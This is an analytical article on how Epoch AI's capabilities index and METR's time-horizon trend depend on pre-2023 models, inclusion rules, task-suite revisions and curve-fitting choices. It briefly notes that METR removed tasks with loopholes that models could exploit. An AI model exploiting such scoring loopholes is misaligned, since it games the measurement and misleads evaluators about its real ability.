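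The Lab had to assume that each new release in a family, such as the main GPT models, tends to improve on the last. Epoch AI doesn't assume this, and its fit uses no release dates. This is safer for measuring a trend, because a score that depends partly on a model's date would build some of the trend into the data. But when a model has few results, the fit has no other information to constrain its score.

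### Four scores in the useful range

On 4 November 2026, Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry published the report that introduced the Bayesian fit, according to Barry's Epoch AI staff page. Epoch AI's methodology of 1 December gives the current, stricter rule, which includes a model only if at least four of its normalized scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9.

| Date | Results needed | Rule on release dates |
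|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Four benchmarks | None from before 2023 |
| September 2026 | Four benchmarks | None from before 2023 |
| December 2026 | Four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 | None stated in the methodology |

It is unclear whether the 2023 cut-off still applies. The current methodology has no date rule, but its "only if" wording allows other conditions. In September the cut-off appeared in the separate list of benchmarks, so its absence from the methodology is weak evidence that Epoch AI has dropped it. The documentation is also inconsistent about the minimum number of benchmarks. On 5 December Epoch AI's page for the index still gave the minimum as four, with no mention of a range.

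If the date cut-off remains, the case for it is weaker now, because the new method deals with noisy estimates one model at a time. It requires four informative scores for each model and publishes an interval, so an old model with four such scores could appear with a wide interval. One argument for keeping the cut-off is that many people who draw trend lines use the published averages and ignore the intervals. The intervals also can't cover problems outside the statistical model, such as a developer's choice of which results to report.

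The reason for the range is that the curve is nearly flat at both ends. Epoch AI's noise model allows for scores to vary less there, which offsets part of the lost precision. Under that model, the error in a capability estimated from a single score is

error in C ≈ 2s / (a × √(p(1 − p)))

where s is the benchmark's noise at a score of 50%. For WeirdML's slope of 0.08 and a noise level of 0.1, which is the typical value that Epoch AI assumes before seeing the data, a score of 50% gives an error of 5 points. A score of 10% or 90% gives 8.3 points, and a score of 1% or 99% gives 25. Four independent scores would halve each figure, if the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes were known exactly. A model with four scores of 1% would still have an error of more than 12 points, close to a year of frontier progress.

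*A benchmark is a sensor* makes the same calculation for the hardest part of FrontierMath, using a simplified version of the index. A score of 50% would imply an index score of 161.6 ± 0.75, and a score of 95% would imply 176 ± 4. The paper's curves depend on strong simplifications, but the uncertainty would grow at high benchmark scores in any model with curves of this shape.

The rule also determines which tests can count for which models. A model's expected score lies between 0.1 and 0.9 only if its capability is within 2.2/a of the benchmark's difficulty, because the log-odds of 0.9 are 2.2. That range is about 118 to 173 for WeirdML and about 135 to 156 for ARC-AGI. For a model near 125, the WeirdML result can therefore count towards the four, but the ARC-AGI result cannot. The same is true for GPT-6 Astra, which led the index in September 2026 with 166, above the ARC-AGI range.

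By the rough conversion given earlier, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 would score between 119 and 125, barely in range for WeirdML. Most earlier models would probably fall below that range, so they would have to qualify for the index on the old tests.

Epoch AI rescales scores on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing gives zero, and this affects which results count. MMLU has four options per question, so a raw score of 25% becomes 0. GPT-3's 43.9% becomes 0.25, which is well within the accepted range, while GPT-2's 32.4% becomes 0.099, just below the minimum.

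Epoch AI also rescales benchmarks with a known error rate so that the highest achievable score becomes 1. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its three easier tiers, so a raw score of 51% becomes 0.9. The documentation doesn't state whether MMLU, with its 6.5% of flawed questions, gets this correction. If it does, GPT-2's score becomes 0.108 and is included, while GPT-4.1's raw score of 90.2% becomes 0.95 instead of 0.87 and is excluded.

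GPT-3 could probably get usable results on three more benchmarks, since it came out in 2020, when HellaSwag, WinoGrande and several of the other old tests were a year or two old. This would be harder for GPT-2 and harder still for the first GPT. The effective floor of the index is the capability below which fewer than four of its benchmarks give a useful score. Epoch AI could lower this floor by adding easier tests, but it gives priority to models that might be at the frontier.

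Unlike a cut-off by date, a range rule selects models partly by their scores, which can flatten a trend. If a weak model's expected score on a benchmark is 8%, the result will count towards qualifying only if the model reaches 10% by chance, so the weak models that just qualify will tend to be the lucky ones. Epoch AI reduces this bias by keeping all of a qualifying model's scores, including those near 0 and 1, so that its unlucky results stay in the fit. The effect on a frontier trend should be small, because the leading models of the day usually scored somewhere in the middle on some tests.

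The exact limits are a matter of judgement. For its separate mathematics and software engineering indices, Epoch AI accepts a model with just two scores between 5% and 95%.

### How far the results depend on the data

In December 2025, Ho and colleagues tested their fit by changing its inputs, starting with the minimum number of benchmarks a model must have been evaluated on. The estimated capabilities stayed much the same, but with a lower minimum, more models came out far higher or lower than expected. This supports having a minimum, although it doesn't show that four is the right one.

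They then dropped some of the benchmarks at random, refitted the model, and repeated this 100 times. The median frontier trend was 0.54 units a year, against 0.55 with all the benchmarks. The middle 95% of the results ran from 0.43 to 0.64, so the choice of benchmarks alone could plausibly make measured progress about a fifth slower or a sixth faster. Changing the benchmark that fixed the scale made very little difference.

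A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% predicted held-out scores about as well as the S-shaped curve did. But the two shapes differ most near the ends, where weak old models have many of their results. On the straight line, a score of zero gives only an upper limit on capability, while on the S-curve a score of 2% implies meaningfully more capability than a score of 1%. The average fit over all models is therefore weak evidence of which shape would place the old ones better.

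Ho and colleagues also checked the effect of relying on developers' reports. They compared the capabilities estimated from benchmarks that major developers had reported with those estimated from benchmarks that none of them had reported. The first set gave estimates 0.12 units higher, equivalent to between two and three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. They used only benchmarks created in 2024 or later, to keep the two sets similar in difficulty, so the comparison does not show whether developers of earlier models reported flattering results on the benchmarks of their time.

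All these checks cover only models from 2023 or later. Dropping a benchmark removes a column from the table of results, and relaxing the overlap rule adds back some thinly tested models from the same period. The close agreement between 0.54 and 0.55 shows that the trend over those years does not depend on a few tests. It cannot show how GPT-3 would score or whether progress was slower before 2023. To examine those questions, Ho and colleagues had to put the older scores back, and the average pace came out lower.

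## Epoch's trend estimate with the pre-2023 models added back

Epoch AI added some older models back for an analysis of whether AI progress had sped up. It found that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that. Removing the older models again barely changes the later figure, but the earlier figure, and therefore the size of the speed-up, depends mostly on four models released within 14 weeks of each other.

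### Which models came back

For this analysis, Epoch AI removed its 2023 cut-off and accepted older models with as few as three benchmark results instead of the usual four. That still gave it only two data points for 2019 and 2020. To avoid a long gap near the start, it extended the record back only one year, to December 2021, which left out GPT-2 and GPT-3.

The dataset covers 149 models over the four years to December 2025, only nine of them from before 2023. Seventeen models, including four of those nine, had the highest score to date when they were released. All 17 had results on at least four benchmarks, so the regular index had excluded the four older ones only because of their release dates. One of the two analysts, who wrote online as YafahEdelman, said Epoch AI uses the older data to check whether a break in the trend line fits well.

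Adding the old models meant refitting the whole index, which could have changed the other models' scores. The rankings hardly changed. Claude 3 Haiku fell furthest, from 97th to 102nd, and the third-largest move was one place. But rankings are a weak check on a trend, because a slope depends on the gaps between scores, and Epoch AI acknowledges that some scores may have shifted slightly. A better check is a comparison with the scores Epoch AI published in September 2026 from a dataset without the old models. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in that dataset and 125.8 with the old models included, while the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 127.6 and 127.3.

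### A line with one bend

Epoch AI fitted a frontier trend whose slope can change once:

best score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

Here t is the release date and T is the breakpoint, the date when the slope changes. The last term is zero before T, so the pace is b points a year up to that date and b + c afterwards. Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates for T, leaving out the earliest and latest tenths of the record, and kept the one with the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. An earlier version of the analysis joined the two halves of the line by a cruder method, but correcting this moved the date by only one day and the slopes by about 0.1.

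| | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pace before the bend, points a year | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Pace after the bend, points a year | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Speed-up factor | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the bend | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

A line that can bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared the two using the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC), which penalise a model for each quantity it estimates. Lower values are better. The bent line had an AIC of 43.6, against 48.8 for the straight line, and a BIC of 47.0, against 50.4. Epoch AI converts these gaps into odds of 13.5 to 1 and 5.7 to 1 in favour of the bend. It also resampled the 17 frontier points 2,000 times, and the bent line had the lower AIC in 90% of the resamples and the lower BIC in about 80%.

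This is decent evidence, but the straight line also fits well. Calculated from the published scores, it rises by 10.9 points a year and accounts for about 94% of the variation in the 17 scores, compared with 97% for the bent line. AIC also tends to favour the more complicated model when there are few data points. The standard small-sample correction would cut the odds from 13.5 to about 4, using Epoch AI's count of two estimated quantities for the straight line and four for the bent one. In its impact report for 2025, Epoch AI called the finding a "potential acceleration".

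The date of the speed-up is uncertain, with an interval of 17 months. Epoch AI connects the speed-up with the rise of reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained by rewarding successful attempts. However, OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, after the interval ends. This may be because the two halves of the fitted line have to meet, so the line can't represent a sudden jump. If reasoning models caused one, the best-fitting line would have to steepen some months before they appeared.

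### How well the early scores are known

Only six of the 17 frontier models came out before the bend.

| Model | Developer | Release | Score | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 104.0 | 82 to 110 |
| GLaM | Google | December 2021 | 109.0 | 89 to 116 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | January 2022 | 110.0 | 94 to 127 |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | March 2022 | 118.6 | 104 to 122 |
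| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 125.8 | 115 to 133 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | February 2024 | 126.6 | 118 to 131 |

The interval for Megatron-Turing NLG is 33 points wide and includes GPT-4's score, while the interval for GPT-5.1, from November 2025, is about 3 points wide. The extreme case is OPT-1.3B, a small model that Meta released in May 2022, which has a score of 50 and an interval from 10 to 119. It could be the weakest model in the dataset or as good as GPT-3.5. This uncertainty doesn't affect the frontier trend, which leaves OPT-1.3B out, but it shows how imprecise a score based on a few old test results can be. When Epoch AI announced the finding, it advised caution with all estimates for models from before 2023.

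More testing could narrow only some of these intervals. Epoch AI's table lists Gopher, GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG as unreleased, along with two models from 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's PaLM. Outside evaluators could never run these models, so their scores depend on what the developers chose to report. If the developers chose flattering results, the early scores are too high and the true early pace was faster than 8.3 points a year.

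In a calculation from the published scores that keeps the date of the bend fixed, lowering all four pre-2023 models' scores by one point raises the early pace by 0.45 points a year and hardly affects the later one. Lowering them by 10 points, which keeps all four inside their intervals, gives an early pace of 12.8 points a year and a later pace of 15.0, so the speed-up almost disappears. Raising them by 3 points gives 7.0 and 15.6, a speed-up of 2.2 times. Errors in the four scores probably go in the same direction, because all four models were scored on the same generation of tests, and a mistake about how hard those tests were would affect them all.

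Epoch AI calculated its interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for the speed-up by repeatedly resampling the 149 models, finding the record-holders in each sample and refitting the bent line. The interval shows how much the result depends on which models are in the dataset, but it doesn't appear to cover uncertainty in the scores, because the method treats each model's score as exact.

The six points also don't fit a straight line well. The best score rose by almost 15 points in the 14 weeks from Gopher to GPT-3.5, by 7 in the following year, and by less than 1 in the year after that. The estimate of 8.3 points a year therefore averages a rapid rise and a period of little change. The rapid rise may be partly an artefact, since its first three points are the models that outsiders couldn't test.

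### What happens without the four oldest record-holders

The best score rose from 125.8 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 127.3 with GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, or about 1.4 points a year. GPT-4 Turbo was released one day after the fitted bend. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, while the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. A trend that begins with GPT-4 therefore starts from an unusually high score, which makes the following year look almost flat.

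The table below shows how the choice of early models changes the result. The first row is Epoch AI's own fit. The other rows are illustrations that apply the same formula to its published scores and keep the bend at 8 April 2024. Epoch AI would re-estimate every score after removing models and search again for the date of the bend.

| Frontier models kept from before GPT-4 | Pace before the bend | Pace after the bend | Speed-up |
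|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 times |
| GPT-3.5 only | 4.5 | 16.0 | 3.6 times |
| None | 2.7 | 16.2 | 6.1 times |
| LLaMA-65B only | 10.6 | 16.0 | 1.5 times |

The pace before the bend varies by a factor of four, while the pace after it hardly varies because it is based on eleven models. Without the pre-2023 models, only GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus remain before the bend, so even a small change in the bend's date can greatly change the early pace. Moving the bend back to the release of Claude 3 Opus at the end of February 2024 improves the fit slightly and lowers the early pace from 2.7 to 1.3.

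The last row shows the effect of a strict cut-off at the start of 2023. LLaMA-65B, which Meta released in February 2023, would become the first record-holder, because no stronger model from that year had come out yet. It scored 109.0, almost 10 points less than GPT-3.5 had a year earlier, and GPT-4 overtook it after 18 days. Counting it as a frontier model makes the early trend much steeper and reduces the speed-up to 1.5 times. Leaving out the old models can therefore exaggerate or understate the speed-up, depending on whether the analyst counts this one model, which was never really in the lead.

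Epoch AI says its conclusions "do not change substantially" if it excludes the older data, but gives no figures. The claim that progress sped up around early 2024 holds in every row of the table. The statistical evidence for a bend is stronger without any of the four old models, with an AIC gap of about 16 instead of 5, because a straight line is a poor fit for a nearly flat stretch followed by a steep one. But the claim that the pace "nearly doubled" depends on the early pace, which can't be estimated reliably using only models from 2023 onwards.

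Epoch AI's resampling does not settle the question either. Only about one resample in 10,000 would leave out all nine pre-2023 models. When a resample leaves out only GPT-3.5, PaLM, which came out three weeks later and scored 114.6, can take its place. The interval therefore describes the uncertainty for a dataset that includes old models, and a sixfold speed-up lies far outside it.

### Testing the method on simulated histories

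Ho and colleagues ran a similar test on the scale used in their paper. They found a 1.95-fold speed-up around April 2024, just short of the doubling they required to count an acceleration as detected.

Their early pace of 0.352 units a year must depend on weaker models from before GPT-4, because GPT-4 scores 1.60 on their scale and Claude 3 Opus, released almost a year later, scores only 1.67. The close agreement between 1.95 and Epoch AI's 1.85 is less reassuring than it looks, because the two analyses use much the same benchmark data and the same kind of fit.

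Ho and colleagues tested the reliability of such a method more thoroughly than Epoch AI did, by generating artificial histories in which they knew the true pace of progress. In a typical history, 600 models come out over ten years, each is tested on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, and only scores between 5% and 95% count. They estimated the models' capabilities from those scores, fitted a line with one bend to the frontier, and compared the slopes before and after the bend.

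With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. Noise mattered more than the size of the acceleration. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long. The 38% false-alarm rate is an average over simulations of steady progress, in which the rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Ho and colleagues call their method "fairly *ad hoc*" and recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study.

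The 38% false alarm rate in the simulations is not the probability that Epoch AI's finding is wrong. Epoch AI judged the bend by AIC and BIC, not by whether the ratio of the slopes passed a threshold, and those criteria may give fewer false alarms. But the simulated models were spread evenly over time, at about 60 a year, while Epoch AI's dataset has nine models for the whole period before 2023, and their scores are among the noisiest in it. The simulated rate could easily be too low for Epoch AI's data.

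### Estimates from 2026

Two later analyses by Epoch AI rely much less on old models. The first, a report from April 2026, kept only one of them, GPT-3.5, using its score from the earlier analysis. This extended the record back to March 2022. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve, including the smooth exponential growth that the earlier analysis had not tested. It judged them by how well they predicted scores left out of the fit, mainly those from the next six months.

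Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, fitted the data best. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. This pattern held for the index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics benchmarks, but not for WeirdML, where a single straight line fitted best. WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change there would have been hard to detect. Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well on each measure, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

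The second analysis, from September 2026, used no pre-2023 models. It gives 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models, a ratio of a little over 2. The slower line starts with GPT-4 rather than LLaMA-65B, because Epoch AI judged GPT-4 to be the first genuine frontier model in its standard dataset. The line continues to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, even though reasoning models had taken the overall lead by then. This gives the slower trend ten models over almost two years and makes it less dependent on the flat year after GPT-4. Epoch AI could test the recent models that extended the slow period, whereas its first analysis had extended the period backwards with old models of uncertain ability.

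The drawback is that the two lines no longer describe separate periods. They overlap for several months, and the lower one follows models that were not the best available. The ratio between them compares two types of model, whereas the earlier ratio of 1.85 compared the frontier before and after a date.

The slower line is also a rough check on the old scores. Extended back to March 2022, it gives about 117, close to GPT-3.5's 118.6 in the earlier fit. For December 2021 and January 2022 it gives 115 to 116, which is 6 to 11 points above the scores of Gopher, GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG. Either the frontier moved quickly in early 2022 or those three scores are too low. A line extended more than a year beyond its data can't show which is true.

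Newer models provide a better test of the pace after the bend. When both lines are fitted to the data up to December 2025, the straight line predicts a score of 156.9 for 9 June 2026 and the bent line predicts 162.9. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released that day, scored 162.5.

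## METR's time horizons, re-measured for 14 of 33 models

Like Epoch AI's speed-up, METR's measured pace of progress depends heavily on a few old models. In January 2026, METR moved its time horizons to a larger task suite. Its estimate of the pace of progress since 2023 rose by about a quarter, largely because 2023 versions of GPT-4 scored lower on the new suite. The doubling time since 2019 stayed the same, but METR calculated it with old scores for the three oldest models.

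### From human times to a doubling time

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 21 tasks, researchers estimated the length instead.

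Each model then attempted each task about eight times. An attempt either succeeds or fails, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h and β are parameters fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The larger β is, the faster success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model should succeed in 80% of its attempts at 15-minute tasks and 20% of its attempts at four-hour tasks. Some tasks are variants of each other, so METR weights each task in a group of n similar tasks by 1/√n.

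The curve has the same shape as Epoch AI's, but METR bases a task's difficulty on how long humans take to do it, not on the models' scores. Leaving out an old model therefore doesn't change any other model's horizon. It can still change the trend line, which METR fits to the logarithm of the frontier models' horizons. In the 2025 paper, the trend line showed horizons doubling every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240.

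### Short tasks for old models

METR's first exploratory measurements also left out older models. They covered only models from 2023 and 2024, on tasks that take a human at least a minute, and gave a doubling time of about six months. That estimate was very uncertain because only two of the models came from 2023. The 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of about three months.

Kwa and colleagues wrote 66 one-step tasks that take a human between 1 and 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password. These tasks let them measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which extended the record back four years to 2019. Few evaluators have built an easier test mainly to bring old models into a trend. Over the full record, time horizons doubled every 207 days. For models since 2023, measured only on the longer tasks, they doubled every 172 days. The difference is within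 the margin of error.

The horizons of the three oldest models depend almost entirely on the short tasks. The table shows average success rates from the original paper. HCAST supplied most of the longer tasks.

| Model | Short tasks | HCAST |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40% | 0% (assumed) |
| GPT-3 | 65% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 98% | 23% |

GPT-2's context window is too short for METR's scaffold, so Kwa and colleagues assigned it zeros on all the longer tasks. They considered this reasonable because GPT-3, a far more capable model, scored zero on them. OpenAI had already withdrawn GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so they tested the closest models still available and plotted the results at the original models' release dates.

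The suite had few tasks between about 15 seconds and 4 minutes long. GPT-3.5 succeeded at nearly everything below that gap and failed at nearly everything above it, so its horizon must lie within the gap. The exact figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. GPT-4 is in a similar position, with a horizon near the upper edge of the gap.

### The January 2026 revision

For the new suite, METR removed 15 tasks, added 73 and revised 53 of the others, raising the total from 170 to 228. Most of the removed and revised tasks had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes that models could exploit. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed humans on only five of the 31. At the same time, METR replaced its own testing software, Vivaria, with Inspect, an open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute.

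The added long tasks made the horizon estimates for strong models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The long tasks add very little information about weak models, which fail them all.

METR re-measured only 14 of its 33 models. The rest were no longer available, would have needed significant changes to the scaffold, or had been far from the frontier at release. The number of frontier models fell from 17 to 11. By March 2026 METR had fitted curves to 20 models on the new suite, including recent ones it had skipped in January, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but the oldest was still GPT-4.

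GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed scaffold changes for tool calling, which matters for the longer tasks, where these three models score zero or close to it. Kwa and colleagues had used only a simple prompt for the short tasks, so METR could perhaps have run the three models, or their substitutes, on those and entered zeros for the rest, as it had already done for GPT-2.

But the results might not have been very different. The new suite still has 66 short tasks, and those tasks determine the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3. That is a good reason to carry over their old scores, but a weaker one for GPT-3.5, because new tasks that take a few minutes could change where its curve crosses 50%.

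### Three doubling times

METR published doubling times for three starting dates. Figures in brackets are 95% intervals, where METR gives them.

| Models included | Old suite, days | New suite, days | Change in doublings per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162 to 223) | 196, with three carried-over scores | None |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) | +26% |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 | +23% |

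METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid on the new suite. The doubling time is 21% shorter, which means 26% more doublings a year (2.8 instead of 2.2), so METR's figure is closer to the change in doubling time than to the change in doublings per year. In a year, the horizon would grow about 6.9-fold instead of 4.6-fold.

The agreement on 196 days is weak evidence that the two suites measure the same long-run trend, because both fits use identical scores for the earliest models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Those three models also have by far the most influence on the slope. They contribute about 70% of the sum of squared distances from the average release date, which determines how precisely the slope can be estimated.

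With the three oldest scores held constant, large changes to other scores have little effect on the slope since 2019. In a rough calculation with the same dates, lowering GPT-4's score by 35% and raising GPT-5's by 55%, as the new suite did, changes that slope by less than 2%. If the new suite had also lowered the three oldest scores by 35%, the doubling time would have been about 185 days.

The revision also made the measured trend depend more on the starting date. Measuring from 2023 instead of 2019 made progress look 18% faster on the old suite, but makes it look 50% faster on the new one. Measuring from 2024 on the new suite makes it look more than twice as fast. Some of this is probably real acceleration, but some may come from joining two sets of scores. GPT-4's score went down while GPT-3.5's stayed the same, which makes the trend flatter between those two models and steeper afterwards.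 METR observed that the combined trend fits a straight line slightly less well than the old one did.

Some readers took the update as news about AI progress itself. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written in response, calls the faster estimates the update's most relevant news and puts current growth at about tenfold a year, against roughly threefold before 2024. Tenfold growth a year means doubling about every 110 days. METR's old suite had already given a doubling time of 109 days for models since 2024, so readers could have reached the same conclusion before the revision. The new suite's 89-day doubling time would mean growth of about 17-fold a year.

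### GPT-4's lower score

The new suite moved older and newer models in opposite directions. These are the re-measured models for which METR's announcement lists both horizons:

| Model | Release | Old suite, minutes | New suite, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (later version) | November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
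| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Comparing just the first and last models, released 986 days apart, shows how much the earliest model's measurement affects the trend. On the old suite, the horizon grew from 5.4 to 289 minutes, which is 5.7 doublings, or one every 172 days. On the new suite, it grew from 3.5 to 320 minutes, or one doubling every 151 days.

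If METR had been unable to re-measure GPT-4 and had kept its old score of 5.4 minutes, the doubling time between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 would have been 167 days. GPT-4's lower score on the new suite accounts for about four-fifths of the additional doublings, and Claude Opus 4.5's higher score accounts for the rest. Re-measuring the later version of GPT-4, released in November 2023, has an even larger effect. The doubling time from that version to Claude Opus 4.5 falls from 147 days on the old suite to 116 on the new one, but it would be 143 with the later version's old score.

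These comparisons use only two models at a time, while METR's trend uses all the frontier models. METR also attributes the faster trend to both lower estimates for older models and higher estimates for recent ones. Some of the difference between 165 and 131 days may come from the choice of models, because the two fits use overlapping but not identical sets.

GPT-4's estimated horizon is unusually sensitive to changes in how it is measured. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed 26 models' results on the new suite. METR assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship between length and difficulty from the data. They found that it is close to METR's assumption over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a human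 20 minutes is not much harder for an AI than one that takes 3.

A model that succeeds about half the time on a 3-minute task will also succeed almost half the time on a 20-minute task, so a slightly different selection of tasks can move the 50% point a long way. When Nguyen and Fithian refitted the horizons, the estimates changed most for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates were outside METR's 95% intervals. Most of these models are from the GPT-4 era, which makes them the oldest in any trend that begins in 2023.

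Nguyen and Fithian conclude from the flat region that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. They don't dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each model's general ability from its results on all the tasks, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, those estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability than of the length of task that GPT-4 could do.

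### Tasks or software

METR changed the tasks and the software at the same time, so it ran some models in both the old and new software to separate the effects. All figures are time horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
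| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | – | – |

On the old tasks, GPT-4o's time horizon fell by a third when METR changed only the software, from Vivaria to Inspect. GPT-4o and o3 both had significantly higher success rates in Vivaria, and METR suspects that its prompts and scaffold suited them slightly better. On the new tasks, each of the three models had nearly the same horizon in both programs.

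Changing only the tasks or only the software would have lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 minutes to about 6. Changing both lowered it only to 5, so there is no single correct way to divide the fall between the two. With Inspect used throughout, moving to the new tasks lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 6.0 to 5 minutes but raised those of two stronger models, o3 (from 78 to 119 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.5 (from 270 to 320).

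GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes because of the new tasks and chance differences between runs, not because of the move from Vivaria to Inspect. METR ran the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1-preview on the new tasks in Vivaria, before OpenAI withdrew the two models. If METR had waited until the move to Inspect was complete, it would have had no new score for GPT-4 and might have carried over the old one.

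This solution leaves a small inconsistency, because the new trend compares GPT-4 in Vivaria with recent models in Inspect. If Inspect had lowered GPT-4's time horizon by as much as it lowered GPT-4o's on the new tasks, from 6 minutes to 5, the doubling time between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 would be about 145 days instead of 151.

METR attributes most of the changes in horizons to the tasks and random variation. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so they measure a slightly different trend. METR had no strict rule for which tasks belong in the suite, and it regards such shifts as a natural result of adding tasks. It still considers the new suite an improvement.

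The shift is more surprising than the confidence intervals suggest. The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211, but that interval describes how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks. Kwa and colleagues had expected the slope to be more stable than individual horizons, because an unusually hard set of tasks would lower every model's horizon together. The January revision instead lowered the horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones, which changes the slope more than moving them all in the same direction would.

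### The March 2026 correction

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had also affected weak and strong models differently. Its fitting procedure had included a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, making progress look faster than it was (METR, 2026). The correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed those of older models less.

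The effect on the trend should be modest. If Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20% and GPT-4's did not change, the doubling time between them would lengthen from 151 to 159 days. METR could correct GPT-4's horizon without access to the model because it needed only the recorded results of earlier runs. An evaluator that keeps the result of every attempt can fix a mistake in its analysis years after a developer withdraws a model, but it can't test that model on new tasks.

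Most of the other analysis choices that METR tested also mainly affect recent models. The most extreme case was Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which had a horizon of about 12 hours. It sometimes fails very short tasks, and these failures make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the change only added successes. When METR used only its private tasks, the horizon was 7 hours and 11 minutes.

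Uncertainty about the human times also matters more at the top of the range. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest listed times are likely to be overestimates, because the highest values in noisy data usually are. METR's rough correction for this lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40% but did not substantially change the horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, so applying it would slow the measured trend.

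The trend is more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler's November 2026 re-analysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, included the uncertainty in human times and the failed human attempts that METR leaves out. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%, but every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR assigned more skilled people to the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and could bias the doubling time.

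### Longer tasks and the next suite

METR (2026) already called the new suite nearly saturated in a progress report for February 2026. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours. According to Nguyen and Fithian, that was the last point added in this series.

METR published its next capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that would take humans far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and judged none useful. In another, models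 were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

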